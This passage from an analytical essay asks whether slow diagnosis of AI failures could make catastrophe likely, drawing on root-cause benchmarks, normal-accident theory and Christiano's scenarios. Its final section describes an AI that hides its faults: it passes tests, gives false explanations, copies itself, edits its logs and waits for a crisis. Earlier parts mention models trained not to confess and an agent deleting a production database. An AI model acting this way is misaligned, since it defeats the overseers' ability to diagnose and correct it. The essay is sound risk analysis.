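$$1-(1-q)^{W/v}$$

If $q = 0.45$, roughly GPT-5.5's score on OpenRCA, and the window is two hours, 20-minute tests allow six guesses and a 97 per cent chance of success, while one-hour tests allow two guesses and a 70 per cent chance. These figures are optimistic, because a model that misreads a noisy counter once will probably misread it again. *EviRCA* (2026) describes agents that freely explore raw data as costly and unstable, and limits the model to reasoning about evidence that ordinary software has already extracted.

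An AI can give a correct answer without good evidence, so an operator who accepts such answers has no good reason to trust the next one. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1 per cent of cases on one application and 29.4 per cent on the other. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a related result about programming agents. Depending on the model, between 0.5 and 23.2 per cent of the runs that passed their tests had reached a correct fix through a chaotic or unverified process. Engineers would save time if they could tell well-supported answers from lucky ones.

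A wrong diagnosis does the least damage when the fix can be undone. If an AI wrongly identifies yesterday's update as the cause of a failure, engineers can roll it back, see that nothing improves, and restore it. Given the same evidence, they should be slower to delete data or retrain a network.

### Investigators with the same flaw

A model that investigates another model may share its weaknesses, particularly if one company trained both on similar text. If both treat a certain kind of bad medical advice as normal, the investigator will not flag it. The two models can also share faults in the software around them. The bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so an engineer using Claude Code to find the bug could have been relying on an assistant that had it.

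The objection that an AI investigator may share the flaws of the system it investigates is weak for many learned components. A language model investigating a fraud filter has a different design and training data, so there is no particular reason for it to make the filter's mistakes. When the system under investigation is itself a language model, operators can use an investigator from another developer, although the two models may still share flaws if they learned from much of the same public text.

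Engineers can rely more on experiments than on the investigator's judgment. If a model investigating a failure attributes it to one line of an instruction, engineers can remove the line and measure what happens. The result doesn't depend on whether the investigating model shares the flaw, but somebody still has to choose what to measure. If neither people nor the investigating model would recognise that the output is bad, no experiment will reveal the failure.

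### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers often plant faults so that they know the right answer. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting an error.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on runs of Magentic-One, a human-designed team of agents. BLADE found the exact step in 80.9 per cent of the runs with inserted errors but only 31.0 per cent of those that failed naturally. An inserted error interrupts a run that was going well, while a natural failure may build up from several small mistakes, none clearly decisive.

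Length probably explains part of the difference. The natural runs average about 29 steps, and BLADE's score on inserted errors drops to 56.1 per cent when agents take more than seven steps. That is still well above 31.0 per cent, but the longest natural runs go far beyond seven steps, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain between runs of equal length.

No comparable figure exists for natural flaws in audits of whole models, because nobody has a list of those flaws to check the answers against. AuditBench suggests that how easily a flaw can be found depends heavily on how it got into the model. Its agent had more success when models had learned the behaviour from invented documents than from example conversations, and less success when they had also been trained not to confess to it. A planted flaw can therefore also be harder to find than a natural one. A fraud filter's mistakes,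 for example, come from its data, and nobody has trained it to hide them.

Cloud researchers can use real cases more easily because engineers write up incidents. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects these reports from five large cloud systems, but the reports leave out incidents that nobody managed to explain.

### The race with faster change

AI also speeds up the systems that fail. In the lognormal model, the chance of repair depends only on the ratio of the recovery window to the median repair time. If diagnosis becomes ten times as fast but AI agents also spread errors ten times as fast, the ratio and the chance of repair stay the same.

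Software companies already change their products much faster than they did two years ago. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures measure output, not failures. Each line of the new code may be safer because models review it, or riskier because people read less of it.

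If the number of failures did grow in proportion, a company would have to investigate each one 45 times as fast to keep the total time the same, so an eight-hour investigation would have to take about 11 minutes. Some of the studies above suggest that AI could do this for ordinary code, but nobody has shown anything close to it for a learned component.

More frequent changes also mean more possible causes when something goes wrong, but this need not slow engineers much. They can undo half of the recent changes, see whether the failure persists, and keep halving the set that could contain the cause. Finding the cause takes about four tests for ten changes and nine for 450. But this works only if the failure appears reliably and has a single cause. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like one vague decline in quality.

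Faster diagnosis doesn't shorten the time before anyone starts investigating. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 was about four weeks old when the investigation began, so an AI that diagnosed it instantly would have saved only the last few days. Detection would have to become faster too, for example by using models to scan users' complaints as they arrive.

A company can also choose not to speed up some of its systems. After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic said it would gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, and add "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before it spreads further. A bad change then reaches fewer people while engineers look for the cause, however long that takes.

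## Does slow diagnosis make catastrophe likely without goal-directed AI?

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system with lasting goals that resists correction or shutdown. The payment service's fraud filter has no such goals, and it won't copy itself to another machine or try to prevent a rollback. Engineers can still run out of time to diagnose its failures, even though the lack of resistance tends to make people think of them as fixable. If slow diagnosis were enough to cause a catastrophe, building AI without dangerous goals would not make it safe.

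A catastrophe here means irreparable harm to a large part of humanity. The bankruptcy of a payment firm falls far short of that, so the argument also needs an account of how losing a system would lead to harm on that scale.

### Writers who expect accidents

Several writers, including the legal scholar Maas, have applied Perrow's theory to AI. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), Maas argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because they are opaque and act on their decisions so quickly that people may notice an error too late to stop it. Competition makes this worse, since an operator who slows a system down to check it, on a battlefield or in a trading market, may lose to one who doesn't. At the extreme, Maas feared a "flash war", in which rival automated systems escalate a conflict much as trading programs have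 set off sudden market crashes.

Maas also thought that opacity makes it harder to learn from near misses. If a valve in a chemical plant almost fails, an inspector may find the wear. People may not know what a near miss looks like in a neural network, so a long run without accidents is weaker evidence that the next year will be safe than it would be for the plant.

But Maas expected less danger where human organisations act slowly on a system's output, as courts do with software that advises on prison sentences. Slow diagnosis could change the outcome in settings like these, which Maas thought more manageable, but hardly at all in the fast ones that worried him most.

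Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, thought a normal accident involving AI would eventually happen. Yet they wrote that "AI models are not tightly coupled", because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to increase but did not expect fatal risks from AI soon.

Their judgement about coupling is now out of date. Teams of language-model agents pass work to each other, and in five of the six frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, a planted error reached every agent. Agents also act directly on live systems, and one deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. A model now writes most of Anthropic's code. But nobody has counted how many essential services depend on links like these, and a firm can still loosen them. Bianchi and colleagues suggested a simple way, having a person confirm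 each operation before it runs.

A more practical scheme comes from Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They list four things that decide whether operators can step in before an accident:

- the delay between the AI's output and its effect
- how well operators can observe the state of the system
- how often and how closely they pay attention
- whether they can correct the problem once they have found it

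The first item largely determines the recovery window. The last doesn't require diagnosis, because Williams and Yampolskiy rate a system as easy to correct if people can turn the AI off without disrupting everything else, or if a backup can quickly take over. They expect accidents and aim to contain them, so where neither is possible, they recommend building a backup that doesn't use AI.

### Christiano's linked failures

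In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a scenario in which a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack strikes a society that depends on AI for much of its work. A few automated systems fail in the unusual conditions. Their failures make conditions even more unusual, so other systems face situations further from their training and fail too. People panic, and the ordinary incentives that hold institutions together break down. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this unless they had already made a large effort to depend less on brittle machines.

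This cascade looks like a normal accident on the scale of a whole society, but in Christiano's account some of the AI systems seek influence, and they stop cooperating once they have more to gain from the collapse than from behaving well. He said the key difference from a normal accident is that people are left with capable, influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of. Without those systems, the survivors would face broken machines and a damaged economy, but no AI would be working against them.

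The same essay describes a slower decline, in which institutions use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. For example, a police force might make its crime figures look better every year by discouraging complaints. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. This is a failure of detection, so a faster method of diagnosis wouldn't help until somebody thought to use it.

### Writers who expect recovery

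The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think people can control AI with methods engineers already use elsewhere. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can also limit each system's permissions to what its task requires and make its actions reversible. None of these methods requires diagnosing the failure. Limited permissions or reversible actions would probably have saved PocketOS from its 30-hour outage.

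Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to punish unreliable AI. They point out that Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence after poor safety results. They think a system must prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones. Such trials should catch faults that appear often, but they are much less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in a war or a flood. A good record in ordinary times may also persuade a firm to dismiss the clerks who could have taken over if the system failed.

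The two researchers accept that an accident could lead to disaster in one way. A company might be so dominant that its failure "might take down civilization with it", for instance if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them. They consider such concentration a bigger problem than the accident itself, and recommend spreading AI among many suppliers. Christiano also worried about how much depends on systems that can fail together. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where Maas thought the pressure for speed would be most dangerous.

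*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes two assumptions in *AI as Normal Technology*, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without making its aims match theirs. The speed of adoption matters even for AI with no goals. If firms adopt a new system everywhere within a year, they will come to depend on it before they learn about its rare faults.

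Resilience also has to be in place before an accident. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's efforts to build it as "underwhelming". The essay is mostly about deliberate misuse, but the hospitals, power grids and small agencies they consider poorly defended against attackers may also be poorly prepared for accidents.

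### Organisations with very few accidents

A second reason to expect recovery comes from high-reliability theory, which began as a reply to Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that do dangerous work under time pressure, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers. One of the researchers, quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*, described the best of them as "nearly error free". *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises the proposed explanation, which is that these organisations have great technical expertise and stable processes, put safety first, and learn from small problems. They also let front-line workers who know the equipment well depart from the rules in an emergency.

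Some of this would carry over to learned components. A payment firm can investigate every odd result, and can let a junior employee stop the filter, without understanding the network. These habits speed up detection and containment. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that permission to speak up isn't enough, because the organisation must also have agreed beforehand to treat the warning as decisive. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

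The other habits would be harder to copy. A carrier's crew can learn its equipment over years, but the operators of a language model may get a new version every few months, and even its developers can't explain most of what it does. An operator who departs from the rules in a crisis would be relying on a much poorer understanding of the machine than a carrier's crew has.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, in which he found many near misses. Maas cites this history as an example of tight coupling, because warning satellites, bombers on airborne alert and command posts were so closely linked that small faults could grow into major false alarms. Sagan sided with Perrow and warned that backup devices can make a system harder to understand. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Leveson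 and colleagues observe that readers can take Sagan's record as proof of either luck or sound defences.

The nuclear record is relevant to AI mainly because it shows that a dangerous system can fail many times over several decades without any of the failures becoming a catastrophe. We can't tell how much of this was luck, because the record covers too few decades and nobody can rerun them.

The two theories may be compatible because organisations change over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an account by Shrivastava and colleagues in which a careful organisation slowly drifts from its written procedures because shortcuts save effort. Its parts come to work more independently, and for years nothing goes wrong. Then an emergency requires close coordination that people no longer practise. Something similar could happen to a manual fallback. The better a fraud filter works, the less often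 clerks do its job, and the worse they will be at it when the filter fails. Even an accident that is certain to happen eventually may not matter in practice if the expected wait is far longer than the system's working life.

### Whether coupling can be measured

All of these predictions rely on complexity and coupling, which may be too vague to test. Leveson and colleagues accept that both make accidents more likely, but they object to how Perrow applied the terms. He rated whole industries, and his ratings fit the accident record badly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, although airliners rarely crash, and manufacturing in his safest, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants with high accident rates.

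Perrow saw part of the difficulty himself, admitting in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from how often it had accidents. If he did, the theory's success at explaining those accidents is not evidence for the theory.

Leveson and colleagues want engineers to rate particular designs instead, and to distinguish kinds of coupling, such as through time, data or control. Their example is air traffic control. Its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it matters, so Perrow's critics were wrong to call it a tightly coupled system that happened to be safe. In the terms used for AI failures, the designers lengthened the recovery window.

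Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory covers only a tiny share of accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* also raises a logical problem. If a system has never had a normal accident, a defender of the theory can always reply that it will have one later.

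Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the argument from slow diagnosis, because that argument depends on times that can be estimated or measured in hours. An engineer can estimate a recovery window before anything fails, for instance by switching off the fraud filter in a drill and seeing how long the firm can cope. Engineers can also plant a fault and time how long it takes to explain. The argument would be wrong if firms with short recovery windows and slow diagnosis lost their systems no more often than other firms.

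Nobody has run such a study, and the estimates could be wrong, as Railway's documentation was about deleted data. The study could also repeat Perrow's circularity if people inferred from the loss of a system that the window had been short.

### From a lost system to a catastrophe

Leveson and colleagues' more relevant criticism here is that coupling and complexity affect how likely an accident is, but not how much harm it does. A toy factory as complex and tightly coupled as a refinery still wouldn't explode. For an accident to do great harm, there must already be a hazard, such as heat, poison, or control over something people can't live without.

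For a single failure, the chance of catastrophe is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(L) \times P(V \mid L) \times P(N \mid V)$$

$L$ means that people lose the system, $V$ that the harm then reaches a very large scale, and $N$ that society can't recover from what remains. Slow diagnosis mainly raises $P(L)$. In the earlier worked example with containment and a 24-hour window, people lost the system in about one in 500 ordinary failures and one in seven failures of a learned component. If the other two factors stayed the same, a learned component's failure would be about 70 times as likely to lead to catastrophe as an ordinary one.

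The resulting risk can still be very small. A risk of one in a billion would become one in 14 million. A risk of one in a thousand would become one in 14, which is alarming, but only because the other two factors were already large. So slow diagnosis can multiply a risk of catastrophe, but only if somebody has already built a system whose loss could cause one.

#### Harm on a very large scale

Williams and Yampolskiy use two factors to estimate the possible damage. The first is the energy in the system, which is low in a household appliance and high in a nuclear plant. The second is the "knowledge gap" between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. A high-energy system gets their worst rating, with harm reaching future generations, only if the knowledge gap is also large.

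Neural networks surely widen the knowledge gap, but slow diagnosis doesn't change the energy. For example, a network that nobody understands can do little damage if it only recommends films. The scheme's risk scores are also not based on accident data.

A device's energy is also a poor guide to the harm its software can cause. Computers count as low-energy devices, but in July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed them around the world, disrupting transport and financial markets. Kroll and colleagues use this failure to show that surprising behaviour is not unique to AI. The failure also shows that software can fail almost everywhere at once without a learned fault.

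For slow diagnosis to make catastrophe likely, a failure would have to do enormous harm and unfold slowly enough for faster diagnosis to help. The most dangerous systems may not be the ones where diagnosis time matters. A power grid can fail too fast for any human to diagnose the problem, while in lending each error does limited harm.

Lending might come closest to catastrophe if most banks rented the same model. If that model underestimated the risk of a common kind of loan, those banks would discover their losses at about the same time, after months of bad lending. The financial crisis of 2008 followed a similar pattern without AI. Kroll and colleagues describe new financial products that made risk easier to hide and gave firms a reason to hide it. The crisis did immense damage, but governments and banks recovered from it.

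#### Many failures together

Few single systems could harm a large part of humanity, so a catastrophe would usually require many to fail together or in sequence. The main cause would be a component they share or one failure triggering the next. Suppose the filters at ten firms all fail on the same day, and each firm has a one-in-seven chance of losing its system. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that all ten lose their systems is about 3.5 in a billion. If they all rent one filter with one flaw that only the supplier can correct, the chance is one in seven, even though diagnosis is no slower.

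The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai point out that layers of protection help only to the extent that they don't fail together, so copies of one language model that check each other protect a firm less than the same number of independent checks would.

Slow diagnosis can still make unrelated failures overlap. If failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ and each takes an average time $D$ to repair, the average number of systems out of service is

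$$N = \lambda D$$

Suppose a country has 1,000 essential systems with learned components, and each has a serious fault once every two years. That makes 500 faults a year.

| Average time to repair | Systems out of service at any moment |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.3 |
| 2 weeks | 19 |
| 4 months | 167 |

Two systems are rarely out of service together if repairs take six hours, but if repairs take four months, a sixth of the systems are out at any given time, even though no two faults have the same cause. This overlap seems the best reason to think that slow diagnosis could contribute to a very large failure, because a hospital can cope without its scheduling software for longer if its suppliers, bank and local ambulance service still have theirs.

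Of the 1,000 systems, 833 would still be working. Operators would contain most of the faults in the others by going back to an older version or a manual procedure, so the work of an "out of service" system would often continue, but more slowly and at higher cost. Overlapping outages become dangerous when one system's fallback depends on another system that is also out.

#### No recovery from what remains

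The last condition is the hardest to meet by accident. After the failures, people would have to be unable to rebuild, even with years to try. Slow diagnosis could hold them back if they were afraid to restart a system they couldn't explain. But they could instead use an older program, train a different network, or do the work by hand.

Whether people could rebuild depends on what equipment and skills they had kept. A country that had closed its manual control rooms and let its engineers' skills fade would have little to go back to. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, suggests one way this could happen. Today, people who put an AI to work often have to understand the job it will do, but they may hand that task to AI as well. Fewer people would then know how the work was done without it. This would also slow diagnosis, so the two problems might well appear together. But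 people would have lost the ability to rebuild because they had come to depend on AI, and a faster way to explain networks wouldn't restore it.

Delay could matter more during an emergency. If a fallback lasts three weeks before food or medicine runs out, a four-month repair comes too late for many people, and the death toll could be very high. But humanity could still recover unless the shortage reached nearly everywhere and no region had enough working systems left to help the others.

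### An AI that conceals its faults

Each step of diagnosis is harder if the AI works against the people investigating it. The fraud filter makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, so engineers can repeat a test and use each result to narrow the search. An AI that conceals its faults may pass the test and fail afterwards. It may give whatever false explanation best protects it, and more tests may just teach it what the engineers are looking for. Christiano warned that giving more power to systems that seem well behaved makes seeming well behaved the best way to get power.

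Containment also gets harder. Restoring last month's version works for the filter because the old file is inactive in storage. An AI that conceals a fault may have had it last month and still behaved perfectly, so engineers would have no good way to choose a safe version. If the AI could also copy itself or change its own logs, they couldn't be sure that switching it off had ended the problem.

A fault without a goal could coincide with a war or a natural disaster only by chance. An AI that wanted to survive its own exposure would have a reason to wait for such a moment. It could also meet the last condition directly, by interfering with the people trying to rebuild. Slow diagnosis does not time a fault to coincide with a crisis or interfere with those people.

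Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a network's insides, use other AI to look for signs of deception, and rely on protections outside the model. The results so far only partly support them, since Anthropic's auditing agents missed a planted goal more often than they found it.

There may be no sharp boundary between goal-directed AI and other AI. A model with no lasting goal can still behave differently when it recognises a test, because its training rewarded whatever scored well. Christiano likewise saw no clean line between a system that pursues a poor measure of what people want and one that no longer pursues that measure. An engineer looking at a failed test may not know which kind of system produced it without a diagnosis.
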